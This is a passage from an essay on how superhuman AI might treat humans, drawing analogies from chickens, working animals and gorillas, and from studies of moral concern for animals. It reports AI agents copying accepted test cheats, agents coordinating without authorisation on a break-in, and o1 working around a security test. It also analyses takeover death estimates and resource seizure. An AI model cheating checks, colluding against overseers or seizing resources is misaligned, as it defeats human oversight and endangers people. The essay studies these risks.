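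Loyalty to the cheater explains little of this. In one experiment, 53 of 84 agents cheated when the cheater recommended the cheat in a chat message, and 54 cheated without the message. A warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite being warned. The behaviour also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Every teammate was an AI, so the experiments cannot show whether agents would have been less likely to copy a human's cheat.

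Coordination requires more than copying. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents had used a shared message board, without authorisation, to cooperate on the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents can cooperate without caring what happens to one another. In a test of loyalty, an AI would have to give something up by staying loyal. For example, the test could offer it a reward for reporting another AI, and then the same reward for reporting a human.

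One of Vaid's experiments comes close to testing solidarity between copies. A reviewer running the same model as the workers decided whether to accept their code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so it didn't cover for its fellow copies. Yet 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", cheated anyway.

AIs could be dangerous together without any loyalty to their own kind. The army that took Tenochtitlán held together long enough to win, even though it included Spaniards who had come to Mexico to arrest Cortés and native allies whom the Spanish later betrayed.

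## Chickens: being useful to a stronger species

How conquered peoples fared depended largely on what their conquerors wanted from them, and the same is true of animals. Humans want enormous quantities of meat and eggs from chickens, which makes chickens the best-documented case of what can happen to a species that a much more capable one finds useful. The capability gap alone doesn't explain how chickens live now. People have kept them for roughly 3,500 years and were far cleverer throughout, but they started putting tens of thousands in one shed only in the last century.

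### From the rice store to the broiler shed

Chickens descend from the red junglefowl, a forest bird of southern Asia that roosts in trees. Peters, Lebrasseur and colleagues (2022), in *The biocultural origins and dispersal of domestic chickens*, reassessed finds from about 600 archaeological sites in 89 countries. The oldest bones they accept as domestic come from Thailand and date from about 1650 to 1250 BCE. Because early chickens appear alongside the first rice and millet farming in the region, Peters and colleagues think stored grain drew the birds to people. If so, neither the birds nor the people planned the domestication that followed.

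Living with people did not change chickens much for a long time. *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* (Bennett, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) compared 486 leg bones from sites across London. From Roman times until 1340, chickens there were about as big as junglefowl. They grew larger until about 1650, then stayed much the same size until 1900. According to *Broiler genetics and the future outlook* (Siegel, 2023), chicken meat was still a by-product of the egg industry a century ago.

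That changed after 1945, when the "Chicken of Tomorrow" competition invited American breeders to produce a meatier bird. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* traces the first commercial broilers (chickens raised for meat) to crosses between the winners. The University of Alberta explains that breeders could work fast because a hen has about 120 offspring a year and a cock close to 1,000, while a cow may have one calf.

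In 2014 Zuidhof and colleagues at that university published a direct measurement of the change. The university keeps two strains of chicken that have not been selectively bred, one since 1957 and the other since 1978. The researchers raised 180 birds of each strain alongside 180 of a commercial strain from 2005, all on the same modern feed.

| | 1957 strain | 1978 strain | 2005 strain |
|---|---|---|---|
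| Average weight at 56 days | 905 g | 1,808 g | 4,202 g |
| Feed eaten per gram of weight gained, to 42 days | 2.88 g | 1.90 g | 1.67 g |
| Feed eaten per gram of breast meat, days 22 to 56 | 28.2 g | 17.0 g | 9.4 g |

The feed suited the newest strain, which may have held the older birds back a little, and the 1957 birds wasted some of their feed. But earlier comparisons, which also varied the diet, attributed 85 to 90% of the improvement in broilers to genetics.

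American firms reorganised farming at the same time. From the 1950s, they brought hatcheries, feed mills, transport and slaughterhouses under single ownership, as *Sources, Transmission, and Control of Salmonella in Vertically Integrated Broiler Chicken Production* describes. Bennett and colleagues report that such firms account for 97% of American broilers, that a single shed can hold 50,000 birds, and that three companies supply 90% of the world's broiler chicks. Between 1960 and 2004, poultry prices in the United States rose half as fast as other prices. The average American ate about 9 kg of chicken in 1950 and 47 kg in 2025.

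Treating the birds better is expensive for companies that compete on price. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* models a slower-growing bird that takes 56 days to reach a slaughter weight of 2.2 kg, compared with about 34 days for current birds. The slower bird would need 27% more feed energy. Feed makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a chicken, so the extra feed alone would raise that cost by around 18%, before the farmer paid for three more weeks of heating and housing.

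### Large numbers and poor lives

About 27.2 billion chickens were alive in 2023, including 8.4 billion laying hens, and people slaughtered 76.3 billion for meat that year. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data, puts the total for all land animals in 2024 at 87.9 billion. That total, mostly chickens, grew by 1.85% in a year, more than twice as fast as the human population. It excludes the male chicks of egg-laying breeds, which can't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Hatcheries kill about 7 billion of these chicks a year, usually within a day of hatching, according to *Defining a Farmed Animal* (Javanaud and Poore, 2026).

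Measured by numbers, chickens have been very successful. Bennett and colleagues think the chicken population is probably the largest of any bird species in the Earth's history, and domestic poultry together weigh about three times as much as all wild birds.

Individual broilers fare badly. They are slaughtered at five to seven weeks, although junglefowl can live from 3 to 11 years in captivity. *The ‘sustainability gap’ of US broiler chicken production* lists lameness, inflamed skin, fluid in the abdomen and the stress of crowding among their usual problems. Sparing them from slaughter wouldn't help much. In one study that Bennett and colleagues cite, keeping broilers for nine weeks instead of five raised the death rate sevenfold, because their hearts and lungs had not kept pace with their muscles. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* cautions that fast growth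 doesn't inevitably cause circulatory failure, so breeders might be able to reduce this harm. The parents of broilers carry the same genes for rapid growth but have to live long enough to breed, so farmers restrict their food.

A stronger species can therefore keep a weaker one alive without giving it a good life. Someone who argues that AI would preserve humans because it would find them useful has given a reason to think humans would survive, but not that they would live well.

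### What farming on this scale depends on

People farm chickens because they want meat and eggs and can't get them more cheaply elsewhere. Plant-based and cell-grown substitutes exist, but so far most shoppers prefer the farmed products at current prices. If a company sold identical meat for half as much, most broiler farms would probably close, even if people's attitudes toward chickens stayed the same.

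Control over breeding explains why there are so many chickens. People also liked to eat the passenger pigeon, a wild North American bird that numbered 3 to 5 billion in the nineteenth century. Nobody owned or bred the flocks, so a hunter who spared a bird only left it for the next hunter. The last pigeon died in a zoo in 1914. A chicken farmer, by contrast, replaces every bird he sends to slaughter. Because breeders choose the parents, they can also reshape the species to suit buyers.

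The people who profit from the birds also lose little money when the birds suffer. A lame broiler still gains weight, and the farm loses money only if the bird dies or grows too slowly. In the United States, the law adds little to that loss. Javanaud and Poore point out that the federal Animal Welfare Act largely excludes animals raised for agriculture, and that the federal humane slaughter law doesn't cover poultry. European Union law requires farms to prevent unnecessary suffering, but producers can argue about what is necessary.

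None of this requires cruelty. Breeders selected for growth and breast meat, and weak legs were a side effect. Most shoppers would rather the chicken hadn't suffered, but they don't mind enough to pay much more. A farmer who loved his birds and gave each of them twice the space would struggle to match the going price. So an AI's lack of hatred for humans would not be enough to reassure anyone. It would also matter what the AI wanted from humans, whether it could get that elsewhere, and whether it had competitors that cut costs.

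### What AI could want from human bodies and minds

Humans would make poor livestock for an AI. A broiler is ready for market in five weeks, while a human takes nearly twenty years to grow up and needs food throughout. Breeding more productive people would also be slower than breeding cattle, since the 48 years between the oldest and newest strains in the Alberta experiment would allow only about two human generations. AI doesn't eat meat. It couldn't use people as batteries either, as the machines do in *The Matrix*, because a body gives off only the energy it took in as food, and burning the food would be simpler. A superhuman AI would also do mental work better than the people it kept.

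The obvious objection to the chicken comparison is therefore that nothing humans produce would be worth the resources needed to keep them. In the long run, this is probably true of anything an AI could make for itself. But for some time an AI might want things that only humans could supply, or that humans could supply using fewer resources, and the danger differs for each of these things.

Physical labour is the most familiar example. If robots remained clumsy or expensive, an AI in charge of an economy could need millions of people to build and maintain its equipment. But being needed for their labour has not reliably protected people in the past. It did not protect the forced labourers in the silver mines of Potosí, for example. The AI would also need fewer workers as robots improved, and it could speed up those improvements itself.

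An AI might also need people with the legal authority to sign its contracts, until the law recognised AIs as persons. A few cooperative directors would be enough, and paying them well would probably be easier than coercing them. Nobody else would gain from the arrangement. Human data, such as records of how people talk and make decisions, would require more people, but an AI could collect much of it by watching them go about their lives. It would need to confine them only if it wanted to run experiments that nobody would agree to.

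The closest match to chickens is an AI that wants human approval. Developers train many systems partly on ratings from people, and a system might come to value high ratings for their own sake. If it cared only about the recorded score, it could alter the record and ignore people. If it wanted approval from real humans, it would need people, and it might then raise ones who were easy to please, or drug them until they were. Breeders did something similar when they selected chickens for weight and got heavy birds that were unhealthy in ways the breeders weren't measuring. A goal this specific isn't especially likely, but the example shows that an AI could need something only humans can supply and still not give those humans a good life.

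AI doesn't control human reproduction, and people would resist any attempt to take it over. An AI able to overcome that resistance would already have won any conflict with humans. Simulated people would be an exception. If an AI could run a detailed copy of a human mind on a computer, it could make a million more without spending twenty years raising them or buying them food. Nobody knows whether such copies would feel anything. If they did, the argument from cost would no longer apply to them, and they could outnumber chickens.

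Competition among AIs could make things worse for any humans they found useful. An extra 18% on the price of a chicken matters a great deal to a firm whose rivals won't pay it, but an AI with no rivals could be generous to its humans if it cared about them even slightly. Rivalry might stop AIs from uniting against humanity, but it might also push each one to use as few resources as possible on the humans it keeps.

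### Butler's dogs and horses

The idea that machines might keep people is older than the computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were developing much as living things had, only faster, and that humans would one day be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected machines to treat people kindly, as people on the whole treat their animals, because machines would always need people to feed them, repair them and help build new ones. He thought that meat-eating had added more to the happiness of animals than it had taken away. Nevertheless, he ended the letter by calling for war to the death against every machine.

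Butler wrote before broiler sheds existed, which partly excuses his remark about meat. Dogs and horses are a fairer test of his prediction. Javanaud and Poore define a farmed animal as one that people sustain or grow under their control, mainly to produce material goods, and mainly for profit, economic security or sustenance. A horse that pulls a cart provides a service, so it doesn't count as farmed, and neither does a pet. Butler's humans would also provide a service, by looking after machines, so they are more like the cart horse than a farmed animal.

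Working horses had hard lives. In late Victorian London, a horse that pulled buses lasted about five years before the company sold it for lighter work or slaughter. Owners fed and stabled their horses because a starving horse can't pull, but they had little reason to spend money on a worn-out one. Donkeys have worked for people for thousands of years, but this has not protected them from being put to a new use. Traders now have four to six million of them slaughtered each year for their skins, which manufacturers boil down for a traditional Chinese medicine.

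Pet dogs do much better, partly because their owners want company. A sick or frightened dog is poor company, whereas a lame chicken tastes the same as a healthy one. Many owners also love their dogs and would pay for an operation that costs far more than a new puppy. But even a well-loved dog doesn't decide where it lives or whether it has puppies, and breeders have given some breeds faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. American shelters put down roughly 600,000 dogs and cats in 2024. Javanaud and Poore count puppies as farmed animals until their breeders sell them, and they cite estimates of 2.6 million such puppies sold in the United States each year and 10 to 20 million dogs killed for meat in China. Dogs are equally intelligent in all these places, so their treatment depends on who has them and why.

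Butler's prediction therefore requires an AI that not only keeps humans but continues to want something that only healthy and contented humans can give, such as their company. Butler's own reason was that machines depend on people to build and repair them, which would no longer be true once automated factories could do both. People who survived after that would have to rely on being liked, as the remaining horses did once engines had taken over their work.

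### Who improved chickens' lives

Chickens can't vote, strike or tell anyone how they live, so every improvement in their treatment has come from humans. Campaigners filmed the insides of farms, scientists studied what hens would work to obtain, and politicians and voters changed some of the laws. In 1999 the European Union agreed to ban the bare wire cages in which most of its hens lived. The ban took full effect in 2012, though it still allows larger cages with a nest and a perch. In 2018 Californians voted to stop shops in their state from selling eggs from caged hens, wherever the hens lived.

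Campaigners have also pressured companies directly. A restaurant chain buys huge numbers of eggs, has a reputation to protect and can change its orders without waiting for a new law. In 2015, McDonald's promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens for its American restaurants within ten years, and it finished about two years early. By the campaigners' own count in 2025, companies worldwide had kept about 90% of the cage-free pledges that had come due. More than 40% of American laying hens lived outside cages that year, up from just over 10% in 2016.

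These gains are real but limited. A cage-free hen can walk about and spread her wings, but she may still live in a crowded shed, and the farmer still kills her when she lays too few eggs. Cage-free rules do nothing for broilers, which already live uncaged on shed floors and die in far greater numbers. Hundreds of companies have promised to switch to slower-growing breeds and give broilers more room, mostly by 2024 or 2026, but far fewer have done it. The most likely reason is cost. Keeping hens out of cages adds a little to the price of an egg, but a slower-growing broiler needs more feed, time and space to produce the same amount of meat.

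Rising prices can also set reforms back. After bird flu made eggs scarce, Nevada temporarily suspended its cage-free law in early 2025, and in July the US Justice Department sued California, arguing that its rules made eggs more expensive. The British government, by contrast, began consulting in January 2026 on a plan to phase out the remaining cages by 2032.

Reformers had the most success where a cheap alternative existed or where few people wanted the product. South Korea and Vietnam are phasing out farms that extract bile from caged bears, and Javanaud and Poore give some of the credit to the campaign group Animals Asia. Bear bile is a niche medicine, so most people lose nothing by giving it up. Germany banned the killing of male chicks from 2022, when hatcheries could already identify a chick's sex inside the egg.

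If humans ever depended on AIs as chickens depend on humans, reform of this kind would require some of the AIs to care how people lived and to be able to put pressure on the others, as campaigners did on restaurant chains. The chickens' supporters were a minority of the stronger species, but they lived in societies where a minority could film a farm, organise a vote and embarrass a company. Even so, they achieved much more for hens kept for eggs than for chickens raised for meat.

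## Wild animals: harm as a side effect

People have pushed gorillas out of much of their range to use the forest for farmland, timber and mines, although most people have no use for gorillas and few wish them any harm. A stronger species can harm a weaker one without wanting anything from it, by taking the land, energy or materials that the weaker one needs. So even if humans would make poor livestock, an AI might still harm them by taking the land they live on.

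The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this "the gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage that the AI researcher Scott Emmons quotes, Russell notes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans, and asks how the gorillas feel about it. The problem is whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Gorillas have neither, because their survival now depends on what humans decide.

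Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports that fewer than 7,000 Grauer's gorillas remain in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, about 60% fewer than some 20 years ago. Their close relatives, the mountain gorillas, number a little over 1,000. Western gorillas probably number over 300,000, but they are declining too. The threats to eastern gorillas include farming, mining, armed conflict and disease. Some of the harm is deliberate, since people around the mines also hunt gorillas for meat, but much of it is a side effect of people pursuing other goals.

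### How few mammals are still wild

Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) estimated in *The global biomass of wild mammals* that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total, or 3 kg for each person alive, and wild marine mammals about 40 million. Livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes and humans 390 million. Wild mammals therefore make up between 5 and 6% of the total weight of the world's mammals, and those on land make up less than 2%.

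These figures are uncertain. The researchers estimate that wild land mammals weigh between 13 and 38 million tonnes in total, while critics who worked from local population densities estimated 55 million for just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al* (2024), Greenspoon and colleagues replied that about 85% of that weight came from ten species and that the critics' method gives unreasonably large populations. Even if wild land mammals weighed 55 million tonnes, wild mammals would still make up less than a tenth of the weight of all mammals.

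*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domestic mammals together. Humans and domestic mammals have since grown to about 1,100 million tonnes, while wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon's team works. The historical estimates rest on limited data, but the change is too large for errors in them to matter much.

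Harm to wild animals looks much milder when measured by extinctions alone. Roughly 80 mammal species, a little over 1% of the total, have died out since 1500. About 2% of marine mammal species have gone extinct since the 1850s, but the combined weight of marine mammals fell by about 70%. Whalers killed many of those animals on purpose, so range loss on land is a better measure of side effects. *Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions* covers nearly 500 mammal species, which lost an average of 32% of their range between 1970 and 2015, and about a fifth lost more than half.

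A species can survive while most of its members disappear. Someone who predicts that humanity would survive alongside AI, as most mammal species have survived alongside humans, still has to say how many people would be left and how much of the planet they would have.

### When taking resources becomes deadly

Humans harm other species as a side effect when they take a lot of something those species need and neither care enough nor gain enough to leave some behind. White-tailed deer and wild boar largely escape this harm because they can live on what farms and suburbs leave them, and they now account for some of the largest shares of the total weight of wild land mammals. For most of the hundreds of thousands of years that humans and gorillas both lived in Africa, there were too few humans to clear much forest. Livestock alone now occupy over a quarter of the world's land, according to *Livestock–wildlife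 interactions*.

AI and humans would compete for electricity, land, metals and water. Humans would be worse off than gorillas in one respect. Gorillas and people both need breathable air and a tolerable climate, so people protect some of what gorillas need when they protect themselves. Machines don't breathe, and with enough cooling they could run in a climate that would kill people, so an AI would have no selfish reason to keep the air or the oceans as they are.

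It is less obvious that AI would operate on a large enough scale. In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel would bother nobody, but the company that built it would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that persist with hard problems. His example is o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that had to break into a program during a security test. The program had failed to start, so o1 found a way to launch a new copy that printed the answer.

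An AI's persistence in a test doesn't show that it would want unlimited energy. But among many AIs, one that kept expanding would be enough to make total energy use very large, unless the others stopped it.

### What sparing humans would cost

Yudkowsky wrote the essay to argue against the idea that AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). The AI would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

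Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. It blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, and the light spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is Earth's distance from the Sun, so Earth's share is (R/2d)². With a radius of 6,400 km and a distance of 150 million km, that is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it.

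Sparing humans could take even fewer resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. The table compares this with two more generous options.

| What the AI leaves for humans | Power (terawatts) | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | About 170,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| As much energy as the world economy uses today | About 20 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 cent |
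| Enough to run eight billion human bodies | 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.04 cents |

The last row is a bare minimum, because growing food wastes most of the energy that goes into it. The shares are this small only for an AI that already controls the Sun's entire output. If an AI still confined to Earth left humans half of the planet's usable sunlight, it would give up half of its possible supply. Humans might therefore be in most danger early on, when the AI has the fewest alternatives to the resources they use.

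A patient AI would still lose very little by keeping people alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that doing so would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. As a result, he expects the AI to lose well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually control. If an AI were willing to give up a billionth of its resources for human survival, that would be twice what it would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight.

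Yudkowsky doesn't dispute this arithmetic. He argues that Arnault would spend the $77 if he wanted to, but that being rich doesn't make him want to. The disagreement is over whether an AI would care about humans even slightly. Many people who replied to the essay on the forum LessWrong, where it is titled *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (ASIs are artificial superintelligences), thought an AI might. One pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times $77. Another objected that humans would be more like a founder who loses her small firm in a hostile takeover and asks the new owner for a pension equal to her old income than like someone asking for a gift.

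The pension comparison is fairer than Yudkowsky's, since humans already have the sunlight. But it relies on a sense of what people deserve, which an AI may not have, and dispossessed people have often received no pension. According to other replies, slight concern might not be enough. If an AI would pay only a dollar to keep someone alive while the economy around her was taking the planet apart, her air and food would soon cost more than that. An AI with a tiny wish to protect weak beings might also have a tiny wish to dominate them, and it would have the resources to satisfy both.

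Greenblatt adds that an AI might be impatient, in which case a month's delay would lose it far more than a billionth of what it valued. Several AIs might be racing each other, and any that slowed down for humans would lose much of its share. An AI might also never get around to such a small priority, as happens in large organisations. He puts the chance of at least slight concern at about 85%, and the chance that it exists and is enough at about 70%. A reader of his notes thought even slight concern was only 10 to 15% likely. Nobody has data that could settle this, so the estimates mainly show how much informed people disagree.

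Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He attributes more than half of the expected deaths to industrial expansion, and most of the rest to AIs killing people in order to take power. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that industrial growth would kill people as a side effect, because they would fight back. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Gorillas, by contrast, cannot organise against a mining company. But being able to fight back doesn't make humans safer in every case, because an AI might attack people who threaten its power stations, while it has no reason to attack people who can't affect it.

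### Is human dominance only one case?

Humans are more intelligent than gorillas and chimpanzees and control what happens to them. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that this is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the lions and leopards they live alongside, but they don't rule either species, and leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. The post finds no general pattern of the cleverest animal in a region controlling the rest, and concludes that something more specific must separate humans from other species.

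Several people who replied to the post thought the difference was accumulated knowledge. Chimpanzees learn a little from each other, but most of what one discovers is lost when it dies. Humans pass on so much that someone with a physics degree can use bronze without knowing how to make it. One reply quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, although they were presumably about as clever then as they are now. This is somewhat overstated, since many of the largest mammals in Australia and the Americas disappeared after humans arrived with stone tools, and hunting was probably part of the reason. But Chapman is right that most of the increase in human power came much later, without any known increase in innate intelligence.

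The objection therefore refutes the simple rule that the more intelligent species always wins. It is less reassuring about AI, which already learns from more text than any person could read and can pass on its knowledge by copying itself. Some respondents thought this would only make AI faster at something humans already do, but speed could still matter a great deal. Another respondent imagined someone who wakes for one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual, and who is completely lost after a few of her own days.

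The leopards also fit the conditions for harm as a side effect. Chimpanzees don't clear forests or build cities, so they never take much that a leopard needs. If AI continued to use little land and energy, its intelligence alone would give it little reason to displace anyone.

### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Some optimists argue that powerful agents with different goals rarely destroy each other. They usually end up in mutualism, where both sides benefit, or they avoid or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves hunt rodents there and leave the baby monkeys alone. People and jellyfish can hurt each other but mostly keep apart, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. On this view, greater capability wouldn't make disaster more likely, because it would make cooperation and avoidance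 easier as well as killing.

The first two outcomes depend on what the weaker side can offer or threaten. Rival gangs leave each other alone because each can retaliate, but that protection shrinks as the gap in power between them grows. Being useful protects the weaker side only if the stronger side acts on it. Farmers need pollinators, but many wild bee species have declined as farmers removed wild flowers and sprayed insecticides. One farmer gains little by protecting bees that will also visit the neighbours' fields. Better communication might allow more deals, just as people might hire ants if they could talk to them, but the weaker side would still need to have something the stronger side wants.

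Indifference is probably the most common of these relationships, but it doesn't reliably protect animals. It looks safer when all the species that humans ignore are counted, because they include deep-ocean animals whose habitat few people wanted until recently. The nearly 500 mammals in the range study are a better test because they live on land that people use. Most people have never thought about most of these mammals, but between 1970 and 2015 the ranges of 345 of them shrank, while those of 131 grew.

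Indifference can also be harmless for a very long time and then become harmful without any change of attitude. The people who first cleared gorilla forest did so because their numbers had grown and they needed somewhere to farm. They didn't have to dislike gorillas more than their ancestors had. Similarly, if indifferent AIs' use of energy kept doubling, a peaceful decade alongside them would be little evidence that the next one would be peaceful.

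### How mountain gorillas recovered

Some people care what happens to gorillas, and they have reversed one decline. The number of mountain gorillas fell below 620 in the 1980s. UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise* reports that by 2018 surveys had found at least 459 in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest and 604 in the Virunga mountains, a total of 1,063. Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 a Ugandan official said early results from a new census show further growth.

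Better counting may explain a little of the rise. The Conversation's *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild* notes that 418 of the 604 Virunga gorillas belonged to groups that were used to people, which makes them easy to count. But it also credits intensive care, in which staff follow these groups every day, remove snares and treat gorillas for respiratory disease. Three governments have also had to protect the forest on their sides of the border through years of war in the region.

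Nearby communities also have a financial reason to put up with the gorillas, because they receive a share of the hundreds of dollars each tourist pays to see the animals. ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park* (2026) describes residents planting trees for firewood and medicine outside Bwindi, so they have less reason to cut trees inside it.

Saving the gorillas sometimes required sacrifices from people other than those who wanted to save them. When Uganda made Bwindi a national park in 1991, it evicted the Batwa, an Indigenous people who had hunted and gathered in the forest. Similarly, if some AIs wanted to preserve humans, they might have to persuade or force others to give up resources that humans were using.

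Grauer's gorillas belong to the same species as mountain gorillas and are presumably just as intelligent, yet they declined by about 60% while mountain gorillas increased. Conflict has kept most tourists away and made much of the forest hard to protect, but numbers have stayed fairly stable in a few areas that local communities manage. The capability gap between humans and gorillas is the same in all these places, so it can't explain why some gorillas did so much better than others.

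Mountain gorillas are still not secure. Senckenberg gives them a recovery score of 25%, where full recovery would mean healthy populations across their natural range. It warns that the gains could quickly reverse if protection stopped. About 450 of the gorillas live in Bwindi, where the forest isn't growing.

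## Moral concern for the less intelligent

Mountain gorillas recovered partly because some people cared what happened to them, and campaigners got many hens out of cages for the same reason. These people had moral concern for a weaker species, meaning they cared about its interests for its own sake. Optimists hope that superhuman AI would have more of this concern than humans do, because it would understand weaker beings better. Pessimists reply that humans understand chickens far better than they did a century ago but treat most of them worse. Both sides assume that intelligence strongly affects moral concern, but in experiments on how people value animals, intelligence explains less than one might expect.

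### Intelligence or species membership

*The moral standing of animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019) presents a scale that measures how speciesist people are by how far they agree with statements about animals, for example that humans may use them however they want. Across five studies, scores varied widely and predicted how much money and time people gave to help animals and what they chose to eat. People with high scores also tended to hold other prejudices. Participants valued some species less than others even after the researchers controlled for beliefs about the animals' intelligence and sentience.

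In real life, nearly all humans are cleverer than nearly all animals, so it is hard to tell whether people are responding to the difference in species or in intelligence. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) used imaginary cases to separate the two, recruiting 2,217 Americans for six studies. In one study, a human and a chimpanzee were both dying of a disease, and there was medicine for only one. Each had the mental capacities of an ordinary animal, an ordinary human or something cleverer than a human. Another study replaced the chimpanzees with monkeys or with extraterrestrials called Atlans.

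| Who needed help besides the human | Chose the human | No preference | Chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chimpanzee with lower mental capacities | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| A chimpanzee with equal capacities | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| A chimpanzee with higher capacities | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |
| An Atlan, from a species typically as clever as humans | 55.1% | 36.4% | 8.6% |
| A monkey | 85.3% | 8.4% | 6.3% |

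The last two rows average over cases in which the individuals' own capacities varied.

The chimpanzee rows show roughly how much each factor matters. Participants answered on a seven-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. When the human was more intelligent than the chimpanzee, as in real life, the average answer was 1.99 points from the middle, on the human's side. When their capacities were equal, it was 1.50 points from the middle on the same side, so about three-quarters of the usual preference for humans remained. Intelligence also mattered, since nearly three in ten participants chose the chimpanzee when it was the more intelligent one.

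Loyalty to the species may not explain all of the remaining three-quarters. Some participants may have pictured the human's grieving family, or may not have believed that a chimpanzee could be cleverer than a person. But the results for extraterrestrials also suggest that intelligence isn't the only factor. In the last study, 57% of participants would harm a monkey to help a human, while only 35% would harm an Atlan, although they rated the two species as about equally intelligent and equally humanlike. The researchers had predicted this because they suspected a bias against anything that people class as an animal.

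Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, describes ethicists as still divided on whether favouring one's own species is a prejudice. This preference does protect some people. Caviola and Wilks et al. (2025) point out in *Becoming speciesist* that humans with severe cognitive disabilities or advanced dementia still have a much higher moral status than animals. Other people value them as fellow humans, whatever their abilities.

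An AI that likewise favored more capable beings and its own kind would have two reasons to put other AIs ahead of humans. Many participants seemed to find favoring one's own kind acceptable. When asked whether an Atlan should save another Atlan or an equally clever human, 40% chose the Atlan, 46% chose flipping a coin, and 14% chose the human. Humans would be safer with an AI that cared about any being able to suffer, regardless of how clever it was or what it was made of.

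### Why children answer differently

If people put humans first because humans are obviously more intelligent, children who know this should also put humans first. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks et al. (2021) asked 207 children aged five to nine and 222 adults to imagine two sinking boats and said they could save only one. When one boat held a person and the other held a dog, 85% of adults saved the person and 8% saved the dog. Among the children, 35% saved the person, 28% saved the dog, and the rest couldn't decide. When the choice was between one person and a hundred dogs, 71% of children saved the dogs, while 61% of adults still saved the person.

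Children valued pigs less than dogs, but most would still save ten pigs over one person. This pattern held even without the children who had saved ten plates over a person, so the others weren't simply choosing the larger number. Results were similar in a second study, which asked what a man who always does the right thing would do.

Children and adults gave similar ratings of how clever humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so beliefs about animals' minds can't explain why the two groups' choices differed so much. Within each age group, people who saw a bigger gap in intelligence between humans and animals favoured humans more, but beliefs about how much the animals could feel made no clear difference. This is evidence against the idea that recognising another being's capacity to suffer is enough to produce concern for it.

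Wilks et al. suggest that people learn the strong adult preference for humans during adolescence, as they find out how their society uses animals. The evidence is only indirect, because the nine-year-olds favoured humans no more than the five-year-olds did, and nobody tested teenagers. The children also came mostly from cities, where they may know pigs mainly from picture books. Still, such a large difference between children and adults who agree about the facts suggests that the capability gap doesn't determine how much a more intelligent being values a less intelligent one.

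These experiments show only how people respond to intelligence in others, not whether becoming more intelligent makes anyone kinder. People usually turn to history for evidence on that question.

### Does concern widen as knowledge grows?

The philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known case for optimism in his 1981 book *The Expanding Circle*. He argued that humans evolved to care about their relatives and their own group, but that reasoning leads them to care about others too. Someone who has to justify his conduct to others can't just say that it benefits him, because that persuades nobody else. He has to give reasons that would hold from anyone's point of view. That makes it hard to explain why a stranger's pain should matter less than a neighbour's, or a pig's less than a stranger's. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because it may take people further than they meant to go.

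Some history fits this account. *Moral value for sentient animals* describes liberal thought as gradually widening the set of beings who count morally, starting with male landowners who had their own armed forces. In 2022 Britain passed a law that treats octopuses and lobsters as sentient, an idea few people would have taken seriously a century earlier.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) rejects some people's conclusion that superintelligence would be benevolent. It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The thesis is a good answer to anyone who thinks kindness is guaranteed, but it doesn't show that kindness is unlikely, because it is about which combinations are possible, not how often each occurs.

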